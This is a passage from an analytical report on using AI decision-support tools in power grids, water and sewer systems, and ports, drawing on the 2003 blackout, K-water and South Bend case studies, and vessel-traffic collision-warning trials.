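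The failing computers automatically paged FirstEnergy's IT staff, who did not tell the control room. The IT staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen. Nobody asked the operators whether alarms were arriving, and the IT staff first heard about the frozen alarms from an operator at 15:42.

MISO, which oversaw grid reliability in the region, might have warned FirstEnergy. But its state estimator, which calculates conditions across the network from measurements and a grid model, had been giving bad results since about 12:15 because the model showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst fixed this but forgot to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on and went to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40 that the runs were off. By then a second line had failed, which the model also didn't show, and an operator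 mistakenly said it was in service. The contingency analysis, which depends on the estimator, did not run successfully again until 15:41. MISO still regarded both tools as under development.

Meanwhile, FirstEnergy was losing lines to overgrown trees. The first disconnected at 15:05, carrying only 44% of its rated load, and two more followed by 15:42. Operators saw no alarms and assumed all was well. Most of their measurements were still valid, but they did not know they had to check them manually for problems. Earlier, at 14:32, a neighbouring utility had telephoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant.

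The grid met the N-1 rule until the first of those lines failed at 15:05. By 15:46, the only remedy was to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. The uncontrolled cascade began at 16:06. Working alarms would have given operators about 40 minutes to act, though they might not have used the time well, since FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis.

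The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force backed a new requirement for at least five days of emergency training a year, using realistic simulations. It also wanted operators, IT staff and supervisors to learn to recognise abnormal behaviour in automated systems, and it wanted independent experts to test control-room software every year.

Much of this applies to AI tools. FirstEnergy had no alarm to report that its alarm system had failed, and an AI detector needs an alarm for its own failure. When the stalled software was moved to a second server, the fault moved with it. A second copy of an AI model would likewise repeat the first copy's mistake if it received the same bad data. A restart is complete only when an operator confirms that the tool works. If a telephone call contradicts the screen, the operator should check the screen. The main difference is that FirstEnergy's software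 stopped producing alarms, while a faulty AI tool may keep producing new and convincing advice.

### Practising and staffing the fallback

A fallback works only if people have practised it recently. In the earlier example, each operator wrote 15 switching plans a year before the tool arrived, but only three a year unaided afterwards. One drill a month without the tool would add 12, bringing the total back to 15.

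Some drills should start with a silent failure. The trainer freezes the tool's output in the simulator without telling anyone, then records how long operators take to notice and then to recover. If they notice after 50 minutes and recover in ten, they need a better warning more than faster procedures. IT staff should take part too, because in the 2003 blackout they knew about the failed servers long before the operators did.

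Staffing is harder, because a tool that saves work gives the company a reason to employ fewer people. Suppose outage review takes 40 analyst hours a day by hand, as it did at CAISO. A company with the tool might have two analysts on duty, working a total of 16 hours a day. When the tool fails, they fall behind by 24 hours of work every day, or about 400 requests at three and a half minutes each. The company needs analysts it can call in, or a rule for deciding which requests to review first and which maintenance to postpone. It should agree on this before cutting staff and subtract the cost from the tool's savings.

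The fallback also needs upkeep. If nobody updates the old forecast or renews its licence, the company won't discover the problem until it needs the forecast.

### When the supplier withdraws the model

A supplier may go bankrupt, stop serving a country or retire a model. Suppliers of hosted language models regularly retire old versions, often with only months of notice. The operating company then has to test a replacement. If this takes eight months (one of historical replay, six of shadow running and one of training), a company given three months' notice will have no approved tool for five months.

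A contract can require longer notice, or let the company keep running the old version on its own computers. Neither term helps if the supplier discovers a dangerous fault. CISA wants suppliers to tell customers about any sign that their AI can give improper advice, and a company might have to switch the tool off the day it receives such a warning. The company therefore needs a fallback that it can use for months as well as for an evening.

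### Reviewing an incident

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) says that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". It places responsibility on the organisations and people whose job was to keep trees away from the lines. Blaming an algorithm for an error is similarly unhelpful, because someone chose the algorithm, approved its use and decided how closely to monitor it.

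Reviewers should establish from the logs what each person knew at the time before judging what they should have done. Staff will say little if every admission can lead to dismissal. The company can promise not to punish honest mistakes that people report, while still acting on recklessness or falsified records. This protection should not cover managers who ignore a known problem. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed before August 2003, and a serious review of those failures might have led to a warning system.

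Each finding also needs a named person and a date. An auditor can check an action such as "From 1 March, the IT duty manager telephones the control room before and after every server restart", but "Improve communication between IT and operations" is too vague to check.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

No public report from 2025 or 2026 seems to document an AI decision-support tool causing or worsening a failure in a grid, water or port control room. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows how many such tools are in use. Connecticut's attorney general told WSHU that utilities there certainly use AI, but his petition says how much they use it is not public.

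Investigators may also have no category for the tool's role in a failure. Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* sorts 15 major blackouts into seven categories, such as extreme weather and control-system malfunction. None covers bad advice from software, whether AI or conventional. If an operator followed a poor recommendation and a line then overloaded, the event could count as an operating error. Poor recommendations that operators catch would not appear.

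Even a complete record would be too short. If all 13 grid companies in NESO's count had used their topology tools for two years without causing a blackout, the rule of three would put the rate of such blackouts below about 12% a year for each company. Together, the companies would need about 32 years without one to show that the rate is below the break-even rate in the earlier example.

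## Water systems: slow processes and public health

Most of the evidence so far comes from power grids, but water systems differ in ways that change how a company should adopt AI. Grid operators may have only minutes to correct an error, while water utilities often have hours of supply in storage. But people can drink unsafe water without noticing anything wrong, sensors drift, and some laboratory results arrive a day late. Many utilities are also too small to employ a data specialist.

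### How long operators have to correct an error

Suppose a tank holds 5,000 cubic metres of water, must keep 2,000 for fires and emergencies, and loses 400 an hour when its pumps are off. If a tool wrongly advises stopping the pumps when the tank is full, the operator has up to

(5,000 − 2,000)/400 = 7.5 hours

to correct the mistake. On a hot evening when the town uses 600 cubic metres an hour, this falls to five hours. A level sensor that reads 500 cubic metres too high would hide more than an hour of the original 7.5. Still, the operator can usually watch the level fall and work out the deadline.

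After a dosing error, the time operators have to respond depends on how soon they detect it. Suppose a treatment plant sends out 400 cubic metres an hour through a final tank holding 800, so badly treated water takes about two hours to leave the site. An instrument that detects the error within ten minutes leaves operators almost two hours to shut the outlet. If the only check is a manual reading every four hours, up to 800 cubic metres may leave the site before anyone notices. A test for bacteria takes about a day because the bacteria have to grow, and by then 8,800 cubic metres could be in the pipes or in people's homes.

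Continuous instruments are faster, but they can give false readings to the software that relies on them. If a chlorine sensor drifts and reads too high, automatic dosing adds less chlorine to bring the reading back to its target. The screen looks normal while the water has too little disinfectant. An AI tool that uses the same sensor will not detect the problem, but a hand-held test could.

### Three uses and their limits

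| | Scheduling pumps | Advising on chemicals | Controlling storm flows in sewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Tank levels, pressures, demand forecasts, electricity prices | Flow, turbidity, temperature, pH and conductivity of the incoming water | Sewer levels and flows, rain gauges, weather forecasts |
| Advice | Which pumps to run, and when | How much of each chemical to add | How far to open each gate or valve |
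| Hard limits | Tank levels and pipe pressures | Water-quality standards; smallest and largest safe dose | Levels that would flood streets or basements; treatment capacity |
| Independent check | A second level gauge | A laboratory or hand-held test | A separate level sensor or camera inspection |
| Worst plausible error | The tank empties, hydrants fail and dirty water leaks into pipes that have lost pressure | Germs or a chemical overdose reach homes | Sewage floods basements or pours into a river |

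### Pumps: saving electricity without emptying the tank

A pump-scheduling tool saves money by filling tanks when electricity is cheap. The main danger is that people use more water than it forecast. Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, allow for this by assuming that the forecast error stays within known bounds. In simplified form, the volume in the tank one hour from now is

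*V* + *p* − *d* + *w*,

where *V* is the volume now, *p* the amount pumped in, *d* the forecast demand and *w* the error, which lies between −*W* and *W*.

If *W*, the largest hourly error, is 50 cubic metres, errors over six hours can add up to 300. A schedule fixed six hours ahead must therefore aim for at least 2,300 cubic metres to guarantee 2,000. Ürkmez and colleagues' method plans in advance how the pumps will respond to each error as it appears. If the pumps can make up one hour's error in the next hour, a margin of about 50 cubic metres is enough. On a model of the network in Randers, a medium-sized Danish town, the method kept within limits better than two standard alternatives, at comparable cost.

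*Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) uses machine learning to choose pump settings, but only from a set of actions calculated to be safe. The safety guarantee is a mathematical proof, and proofs of this kind do not protect against a faulty level sensor.

Larger energy savings have come with weaker protection against unsafe pressures. *WaterAdmin* (2026) adds a language model that sets targets for a machine-learned pump controller. In simulation, the combination used 71.2% less energy than the controller alone. Raising water to a given height takes a fixed minimum of energy, so a cut that large suggests the comparison controller was wasteful. The study measures how often pressures break their limits, but the system does not guarantee that they stay within them. A utility would need to add that protection before using the tool.

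### Chemicals: a test the grid doesn't have

Treatment plants add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together so they settle or get caught in the filters. Operators traditionally choose the dose with a jar test, in which they add different doses to several jars of incoming water, stir them, let them settle and compare the results. *Innovative approaches to greywater micropollutant removal* notes that the test is slow, expensive and prone to human error, and that changes in the incoming water affect the result. The paper describes a model that predicts the dose from eight measurements, including turbidity, alkalinity and temperature.

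K-water, South Korea's state water company, automates the whole process. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes software that sorts incoming water into ten types, such as muddy or rich in algae, and predicts a dose for each. K-water says operators take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the water. The software recalculates the dose every one to five minutes, or 288 to 1,440 times a day. Nobody could review that many recommendations, so the software also adjusts the dose itself. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, people have little involvement in setting dosing rates at K-water's Hwaseong plant, though it still has 25 employees.

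The limits on such a system therefore matter more than an approval button. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (2026) recommends leaving final settings to conventional controllers, which ignore tiny changes, hold each setting for a minimum time and restrict how fast it can move. Suppose the correct dose is 30 milligrams per litre, a faulty model outputs 10, and the controller lets the dose change by only 2 an hour. The dose takes ten hours to reach the wrong value, so staff have a good chance of noticing the error first.

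The same restriction would delay a correct response when a storm muddies the river. A plant could let the coagulant dose rise faster than it falls, because too little coagulant is usually more dangerous than too much. It would still need a maximum dose. *Towards Intelligent Membrane Systems* warns that both underdosing and overdosing do harm in membrane plants, which filter water through very fine pores.

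The 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, which did not involve AI, shows how much harm an error in water treatment can do. Operators at one plant were having trouble finding the right dose of a recently adopted coagulant, and the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, which chlorine barely affects, passed through the filters. About two weeks after the water's turbidity began to rise, the city told people to boil their water. The usual estimate is that about 400,000 people fell ill.

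Water companies can test a tool's advice more directly than grid companies can. A grid company can only simulate a switching plan that its operator rejected, but a water company can try a rejected chemical dose in a jar of water. Many plants also have parallel treatment lines fed by the same water, so one line can follow the tool while the other follows the operator. Jar tests don't reproduce the filters, and staff have to protect customers from mistakes on either line, but both methods give much better evidence than comparing results with last year's.

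### What the Korean plants have measured

Shin reports that K-water's first trial, at Hwaseong in 2019–2020, cut chemical use by 4%. K-water then built a pilot and extended the system to 43 plants by 2024. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, reports cuts of 14% in chemical use and 10% in electricity use at the same plant. It gives no baseline or period, so it is hard to tell whether the larger chemical saving reflects an improvement in the system or a different way of measuring.

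Chemicals are also a minor part of K-water's case for the system. By the company's own figures, the whole programme cost about $35 million and its estimated annual savings are about $6.8 million, including $3.15 million from fewer inspections and $1.94 million from chemicals and disinfection. The chemical saving averages about $45,000 a year for each of the 43 plants. At this rate, the programme would take roughly five years to pay for itself, before maintenance.

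In December 2025, the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology (KICT) announced a 12-week test of a system in which seven AI models predict the coagulant dose every hour. A digital twin checks each prediction before the plant uses it. The plant used 6.88% less coagulant than with previous methods, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, and turbidity (cloudiness) stayed at or below 1 NTU.

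Whether 1 NTU is good depends on where the plant measured it. It would be respectable for water leaving a settling basin, but US rules generally require filtered water to measure 0.3 NTU or less in 95% of each month's readings. Twelve weeks also cover only one season, and cleaner river water could explain some of the saving. Neither K-water nor KICT seems to have published a comparison on parallel treatment lines.

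The South Korean city of Daejeon put automatic AI coagulant dosing into full operation at its Wolpyeong plant in May 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reports an expected saving of about 5%.

### South Bend's sewers

The longest-running case is in South Bend, Indiana, a city of about 100,000 people. Many of its sewers carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipes, which overflow into the St. Joseph River in heavy rain. The city used to discharge 1–2 billion gallons a year this way, and also had 25–30 overflows a year in dry weather, according to *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2018), a set of case studies from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

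South Bend began installing more than 120 sensors in 2008 and in 2012 launched automatic control of valves on nine pipes leading to the main sewer. Small programs called agents represent different parts of the network and trade spare pipe capacity with each other. The valves then hold water back where there is room and release it where the sewer can carry it. Staff can override the system and operate any valve themselves.

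Between 2008 and 2014, overflows fell by about 1 billion gallons a year, or 70%. How much of this was due to the software is unknown. The City of South Bend credits a cut of over 75% to the first phase of its programme, which cost nearly $150 million and also gave some neighbourhoods separate pipes for rainwater and sewage. The dry-weather overflows stopped within 12 months of the first sensors, before the city had any automatic valves, because blockages were found sooner.

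Whether this system counts as AI depends on the definition. Researchers have long treated trading agents as part of AI, but the method EPA describes is optimisation, and nothing in the description involves learning from data. Landers (2021) reports that the system also includes a hydraulic model and some machine learning, which helps predict how the sewers will respond to coming weather. No published figure separates the benefit of the machine learning from that of the rest of the system. The city's engineers call it a decision-support system, but it moves valves without human approval, so in this respect it is automatic control.

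### How a court agreement changed the design

In 2012 South Bend settled a pollution case with the federal and state governments through a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The decree required nine underground storage facilities, including a large tunnel. The city had not yet gathered enough sensor data to influence the plan. Its director of public works, Eric Horvath, told Landers that many of the largest structures were the wrong size.

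The city used the data to negotiate a new agreement in 2021. The agreement cut the expected cost of the remaining work from $713 million to $276 million and moved the deadline from 2031 to 2038, but it set stricter limits. According to the Justice Department, the old plan allowed 46.9 million gallons of overflow a year, with *E. coli* at 15,000 counts per 100 millilitres. The new one requires the city to treat nearly all overflow to below the state's limit of 235 counts.

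The Justice Department's *Amended Consent Decree* (2021) specifies what South Bend must build and how much may overflow, but not which algorithm to use. It requires several actively controlled gates and four storage basins with a combined minimum of 12.6 million gallons. In a year with typical rain, at most 800,000 gallons may overflow untreated, in no more than three events. South Bend can therefore improve its control software without renegotiating the decree, but better software doesn't entitle it to build smaller basins. This is sensible because the basins still hold water when the software fails.

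In October 2024, an automated valve in South Bend's sewer system stuck closed, a second pipe was blocked, and sewage overflowed in dry weather for up to three days. The city's *Great Lakes Basin Combined Sewer Overflow Permittee 2024 Annual Notice* describes sensors that update every five minutes and alarms at 70% and 90% of the overflow level. Yet according to its *CSO Monthly Report of Operation*, staff discovered the overflow at this outfall, which had no flow meter, through a camera inspection and could only assume when it had started.

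EPA reports that automatic control in Wilmington, Delaware, fell short of expectations until engineers found problems their model had left out. Pipes were up to half full of sediment or roots, and pumps were running on different logic from what was on record. As a precaution, engineers in Philadelphia modelled a stormwater pond with its automatic outlet valve stuck shut during a storm expected once a century, and found that the pond would still hold the water safely.

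### Who answers in Indiana

Indiana requires a state-certified operator to be in charge of each water or sewage treatment plant. The state can suspend or revoke the certificate of an operator who fails to use reasonable care or judgment. This is a lower threshold for discipline than the gross or repeated negligence in NERC's rules for grid operators. An operator who accepts a chemical dose recommended by an AI tool would have to show that a careful operator could have done the same, for example because a jar test supported the dose.

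Under federal drinking-water rules, the utility must warn customers of the most serious dangers within 24 hours. South Bend's decree sets the same time limit for telling regulators about a violation that may immediately threaten health or the environment. A city official also certifies each monthly overflow report under penalty of law, including the volumes that are estimated by a computer model because most outfalls have no meter.

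South Bend can't defend itself by blaming its staff or contractors. In 2024 temporary pumps run by a contractor stopped for refuelling during a repair. Sewage overflowed, and the city had to report it. The same rule would presumably apply if a software supplier's algorithm closed the wrong gate.

The decree's penalties are small compared with the grid's. A breach of its main requirements costs $1,000 a day at first and $4,000 a day after a month. A year-long breach would cost about $1.4 million, less than the maximum penalty for a single day's violation of a grid reliability standard. South Bend had far more to gain from the $437 million it no longer had to spend on construction.

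### Small utilities: sharing the work

Large utilities have been slow to adopt AI, and small ones have fewer people to try it. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey published in 2023, found that 12 of 49 large US utilities had used some form of AI, mostly in experiments. Adoption has probably grown since. *The Augmented Operator* (Dhanasekar, Meeker and Karmous-Edwards, 2026) cites a projection that 30–50% of the utility workforce will retire within a decade. Those retirements would make help from AI more attractive, but would also remove the people best able to check it.

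Chemical savings alone will rarely justify the expense of a specialist. If a small plant spends $40,000 a year on coagulant, KICT's 6.88% saving would be worth about $2,750. Ten plants sharing a specialist who costs $150,000 a year would each pay $15,000. A better reason to share a specialist is that they might catch a failing sensor or a bad dose that nobody on site would recognise.

*Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* proposes an advisory tool for the tanks in which bacteria break down sewage sludge, and describes it as especially valuable at plants with late laboratory results or few staff. Staff at those plants would also find its advice hardest to check. So far the tool has run only on simulations and past records.

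Several groups are trying to share the cost of testing AI. Wastewater Digest's *Stantec to lead WRF project applying AI to wastewater operations* describes a 31-month project at two US utilities, in Maryland and Virginia. The Water Research Foundation pays half, other utilities can observe, and all these utilities should get a guide to judging costs and choosing tools. In South Korea, K-water has developed ways to assess how ready local water systems are for AI and plans to advise local governments.

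A plant can rely only partly on results from other plants. If ten plants each run a dosing tool for 100 independent days without a bad dose, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance of a bad dose at 0.3% a day, compared with 3% for one plant's results alone. The 0.3% figure applies only if the plants have similar water and equipment. Results from nine plants that draw from calm lakes provide little evidence about a tenth that draws from a river that turns brown after every storm.

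A small utility can borrow test cases, contract terms and a specialist, but it has to run the tool on its own water through a wet season before relying on it. It also has to set its own dose limits and keep someone on duty who can run the plant by hand. Under South Bend's decree, the city remains legally responsible for meeting the terms even if it hands its sewer system to another operator.

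## Ports: advice shared among ships, pilots and terminals

South Bend answers for its sewers even when a contractor makes the mistake, but no single body answers for a port in that way. The people who bring a ship in work for several employers, and a tool that advises one of them often depends on the others to act.

### Who decides what

| Who | Main decisions | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's master | Course, speed and whether to enter at all | Shipping company or crew manager |
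| Pilot | Steering orders in local waters, which the master can overrule | Pilots' association or port authority |
| Vessel traffic operator | What to tell ships and, in some waters, which may proceed | Coastguard or port authority |
| Harbour master | Whether the port is open and which ships may move | Port authority |
| Terminal planner | Which berth, cranes and yard space a ship gets | Terminal company |

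The master, assisted by a pilot, is traditionally responsible for the ship's course and speed, according to IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*. Liability for a pilot's mistake varies by country. British law holds the shipowner liable even where a pilot is compulsory. American courts have traditionally held the ship itself, but not the owner personally, liable for a compulsory pilot's negligence, so claimants can have the ship seized.

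Suppose a forecasting tool predicts that a container ship will be two hours late and recommends giving its berth to a smaller ship anchored offshore. If the terminal's planner accepts, the smaller ship's master has to raise anchor early, a pilot and two tugs have to come sooner, and the traffic centre has to fit the ship between others in the channel. Any of them can refuse, but most never saw the recommendation or the data behind it. If the smaller ship runs aground, the dispute could involve a Greek owner, Panama as the flag state, a Dutch pilot and a terminal whose only contract is with the shipping line.

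### Informing, advising and instructing

When a vessel traffic operator radios a tool's output to a ship, the type of message determines how much responsibility shifts from the ship to the shore. Under the IMO rule quoted in IALA's *Provision of a VTS* (2021), ships should take advice into account but may disobey an instruction only for safety or environmental reasons.

If a vessel traffic centre only reports that a ferry is crossing ahead, it is responsible for the accuracy of the report, and the ship's master is responsible for what the ship does next. If the centre gives advice, it may also have to show that the advice was reasonable. An instruction shifts the most responsibility to the centre, though a master who obeys an obviously dangerous instruction is still at fault.

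If an AI tool displays "Steer 280 degrees", a hurried operator may pass it on to the ship as an order. IMO's 1997 guidelines, since replaced, told centres to instruct ships only on the result they wanted, such as staying out of a channel, and to leave course and engine orders to the master or pilot. An AI tool could follow the same rule, because the people on the bridge may know about a weak engine or a fishing boat that the centre can't see.

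In November 2007 the container ship *Cosco Busan* was leaving San Francisco Bay in thick fog. About three minutes before it hit a bridge, the traffic centre told the pilot what heading its screen showed and asked what he intended. He replied that he was steering a different heading, and the centre gave no instruction. The ship spilled more than 50,000 gallons of fuel oil. The pilot went to prison for ten months, and the company managing the ship paid $10 million. Federal investigators asked the Coast Guard to give its centres clearer guidance on when to use their power to direct ships. Even with an AI warning, the centre's operator would have had to decide whether to use that power.

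### Advice, cranes and crewless boats

Port authorities often present advisory tools alongside machines that act on their own. Singapore's Tuas port had 12 berths in operation by December 2025 and will be the world's largest fully automated container port when complete, according to *Securing Singapore's Maritime Future*, the annual report of the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore (MPA). MPA's *Strengthening Maritime Competitiveness and Operational Excellence* describes plans to expand trials of unmanned patrol and seabed-survey boats from the second half of 2026. These machines belong near the top of the ladder of authority levels, so their results do little to show whether a planner or traffic operator decides better with advice.

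### Berth plans: mistakes that cost hours

Berth planning is hard because there are so many combinations. The engineer Shinkyu Park explains in Arab News' *How AI could ease congestion at Saudi ports* that twenty ships can queue in about 2.4 quintillion orders, even before anyone assigns cranes or yard space. Most mistakes waste time and money, and a planner can often correct them before the ship arrives. Park's exception is berthing a ship with hazardous cargo beside certain others, which experienced staff know to avoid, though such rules are rarely written down. A company should write them down and build them into a tool as fixed limits before letting it propose berths.

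*Vessel arrival planning with full information* (2025) presents an algorithm that eliminated waiting for every ship in all the scenarios tested. The algorithm assumes full information, which ports rarely have.

When a container ship is about 40 nautical miles from Rotterdam, an automatic notice goes to the harbour master's planners, shipping agents, pilots and tug companies, according to Riviera's *Ports in Europe are introducing digitalisation to plan ship calls*. At 15 knots, that gives them about two hours and 40 minutes to prepare.

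In 2025 the port authority went further with a trial for feeders, the smaller container ships that link Rotterdam to regional ports. Port of Rotterdam reports that two terminal companies and two shipping lines shared data with an optimiser that proposed berth plans. Terminals could reserve parts of a quay or fix the times of large ocean-going ships, and everyone could accept or reject the advice. But the data lacked some information about the ships' routes between terminals, their flexibility and the restrictions that applied.

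Someone also had to decide how to divide the reduction in waiting time among the participants, which was a setting in the optimiser. Suppose one plan saves the first shipping line 12 hours but adds two hours to the second line's wait, while another plan saves each line four hours. The first plan saves two more hours in total, but the second line has good reason to reject it. A grid company seldom needs a competitor's consent to plan its own network.

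The port authority has not published a saving from the pilot. Feeders waited an average of 12.9 hours in port in 2025, 44.5% longer than in 2024, even though they made 10.3% fewer calls. At an assumed €600 an hour, the year's 23,759 hours of waiting cost about €14 million. Port of Rotterdam's *Port Performance Insights 2025* attributes longer waits across the port to market conditions, strikes and weather, so the increase doesn't show that the optimiser failed.

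Older success stories are hard to interpret for the same reason. MarineLink's *Port of Rotterdam Activates AI Vessel Platform* credits AI with cutting ships' waiting times by 20%. PortNews' *The use of Nextlogic at the Port of Rotterdam* reports that inland vessels using a shared scheduling system saved 20% of their time in port, but those that joined may have been the easiest to schedule. A port could get better evidence by using an optimiser's advice in alternate weeks, chosen in advance. Grid companies can rarely risk such a trial, but a poor berth plan usually causes only a few hours' delay.

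The clearest recent result comes from Incheon in South Korea, where an AI system began forecasting ships' arrivals at the port's lock in June 2026. Over five months, its average error was 4.5 minutes, compared with 18.8 minutes for the times ships reported themselves, according to PortNews' *Incheon port cuts vessel arrival forecast errors by 76% using AI*. Pilots, tug crews and mooring crews waited less as a result, but the report gives no figure for the reduction. The comparison also omits the obvious conventional method, dividing the remaining distance by the ship's current speed.

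### Fifteen minutes to avoid a collision

Collision warnings leave much less time to correct a mistake. Two ships five nautical miles apart and closing at 20 knots will meet in 5/20 of an hour, or 15 minutes. The times below are illustrative:

| Step | Minutes | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic operator notices the danger | 3 | 12 |
| Operator discusses it with a colleague | 1 | 11 |
| Radio contact, including one repeated call | 3 | 8 |
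| Master and pilot agree on a turn | 2 | 6 |
| Ship settles on its new course | 4 | 2 |

If one ship is doing 10 knots and turns by 30 degrees, it moves sideways from its original course at 10 × sin 30° = 5 knots, or about 150 metres a minute. Ignoring any sideways movement during the turn, it moves about 300 metres sideways in the last two minutes, which is less than the 400-metre length of the largest container ships.

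A tool that saves the operator two minutes would double the sideways distance to about 600 metres. But even a perfect tool could save only the four minutes in the first two rows. The remaining nine minutes depend on the radio, the people on the bridge and the weight of the ship. If the ships were closing at 30 knots, they would meet in ten minutes, before the 13 minutes of steps were finished. The steps would have to start when the ships were more than 6.5 nautical miles apart.

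### What the traffic-centre trials found

The Japanese technology company Fujitsu and MPA tested a collision-risk tool on past traffic in the Singapore Strait, with help from about ten MPA officers over 24 months. Manifold Times' *Fujitsu and MPA in Singapore Straits marine traffic risk analysis study* reported in 2019 that the tool flagged risks about ten minutes before a near miss. In theory, this gave operators about five minutes' lead time. In the example above, radio contact and everything after it take nine minutes, so a flag ten minutes ahead would leave one minute to spare.

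In a 2019–2020 trial in Tokyo Bay, six experienced controllers and instructors worked through simulated traffic based on past near misses. The researchers analysed 36 patterns with and without the tool. With it, controllers warned ships about two minutes earlier on average and issued nearly twice as many warnings, according to Fujitsu (2020). The company counted the extra warnings as a safety benefit. Some may have made traffic safer, but they also take up radio time. For example, if an operator gives ten three-minute warnings an hour, doubling the number would fill the hour.

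Bends in a shipping lane can cause unnecessary alerts, because software that assumes ships will continue in a straight line may predict a collision between two ships that are safely following the channel. Fujitsu (2021) reports that its next version, which allowed for curved routes, cut unnecessary alerts by about 90% in a second Tokyo Bay trial that ended in September 2021. That makes it easier for operators to take each alert seriously, provided the new version still detects real dangers.

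Singapore has since begun work on a larger vessel traffic management system. Three suppliers delivered prototypes in July 2025, after 15 months of development, and MPA used them to test functions in simulated scenarios. Kongsberg's *AI-Enabled Next Generation Vessel Traffic Management System in Singapore* describes one supplier's design, which includes tools to find traffic hotspots and model how plumes spread. MPA's report for 2025 describes live operation as still to come. No figures on earlier warnings or missed dangers seem to have been published by early December 2026.

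### A second adviser on the bridge

Ships increasingly carry their own advisory tools, such as Orca AI's system, which uses cameras to detect other vessels. Orca AI and the insurer NorthStandard studied 139 ships over 10.8 million nautical miles. Serious close encounters were 52% less frequent in months 10–12 after installation than in the first three months, according to MarineLink's *Study From Orca AI, NorthStandard Highlights Role of of AI* (2026). The fall was smaller in crowded waters, at 36% in the North and Baltic Seas and 18% in the China Sea and Sea of Japan.

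The supplier and an insurer made this comparison using data from before and after the system was fitted. For a ship fitted in January, that means comparing autumn with winter, and routes or crews may also have changed. PortNews' *Singapore shipowner Eastern Pacific Shipping expands Orca AI navigation system* reports that close encounters per 1,000 nautical miles fell by 48% in a separate five-ship trial. The owner then ordered the system for dozens more ships.

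Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, tested how accurately the same system detects targets. On an 828-mile voyage with 739 targets, the system achieved 94% precision (the share of its detections that were real) and 98.6% recall (the share of real targets it detected), according to MarineLink's *AI at Sea*. It therefore missed about ten targets. These are good results for detection, but the test did not measure whether crews make better decisions with the system.

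Crews may also ignore a tool or leave it off. Britain's marine accident investigators warned in July 2025 that people are poor at monitoring and can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them, according to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026). When the ship and the traffic centre use different tools, they may receive conflicting advice. The master and operator then have to resolve the conflict by radio, and they may not have enough time to do so.

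### Recorded tracks and simulated crews

Ports have plenty of data for historical replay because ships broadcast their positions and centres store them. Testers can run a tool on data from the minutes before a known near miss to see when it would have given a warning. They can't tell how the crew would have responded, so the Singapore lead time was only theoretical.

A simulation has to supply the crew's response, and it is easy to make simulated crews too obedient. Suppose 90% of real crews hear the call, 95% of those understand it, and 80% of those act in time. A warning that prevents every collision in the simulator would then work in

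0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 68%

of real cases. Crews also react to each other. In 1956 the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* had each seen the other on radar. One turned left to pass at a greater distance, the other turned right, and they collided, killing 51 people. A simulation in which only one ship responds would miss this.

Bridge simulators with real mariners are better. A port could link two simulators to a simulated traffic centre, have some crews miss the first call, and measure the time from the alert to the change of course. Like grid operators in training, these mariners would expect trouble and probably react faster than usual, but the port's archive can help correct for this. Testers can match radio recordings with ship tracks to measure how long crews took to respond to past warnings, then include the slow responses in the simulation.

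### What the dockworkers' contract allows

On the quayside, a port may also need its workers' agreement. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) represents their employers. After a three-day strike in October 2024 and a long dispute over automation, ILA members voted nearly 99% in favour of a new contract in February 2025, according to the ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025). The contract runs until 30 September 2030.

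USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) argued that most of these ports have no spare land, so they have to move more containers through the space they have. It cites a terminal that nearly doubled its volume with modern stacking cranes, while its daily workforce rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200. When talks broke down, the union, ILA, said that it welcomes technology that improves safety and efficiency as long as a person stays in control, but that even partial automation replaces jobs.

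USMX's example is good evidence that the cranes save land, but weaker evidence about jobs, because container traffic and the workforce roughly doubled together, and some of the cargo may have come from competing terminals. The union's fear is reasonable at a terminal whose traffic isn't growing.

USMX and ILA's *Master Contract* bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes and fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". But it allows new stacking cranes to be operated remotely, with at least one worker per machine while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. It also commits both sides to using technology that assists those workers.

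For other new technology, the employer must notify the union of the expected effects on safety, productivity and staffing before buying anything. Local talks can take 120 days. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. If it remains unsettled, it goes to arbitration within another 30 days, and the arbitrator has 30 days to decide once the hearings end. A dispute that uses every stage can take 210 days plus the time for hearings. Each terminal needs its own agreement. A minor change that affects no jobs, duties or hours can skip the procedure if the committee's two heads agree, and they have 15 days to answer.

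FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval* reports that Dennis Daggett, the union's executive vice president, described the terms as requiring mutual consent. His description is only partly true, because an arbitrator can impose a settlement that one side dislikes.

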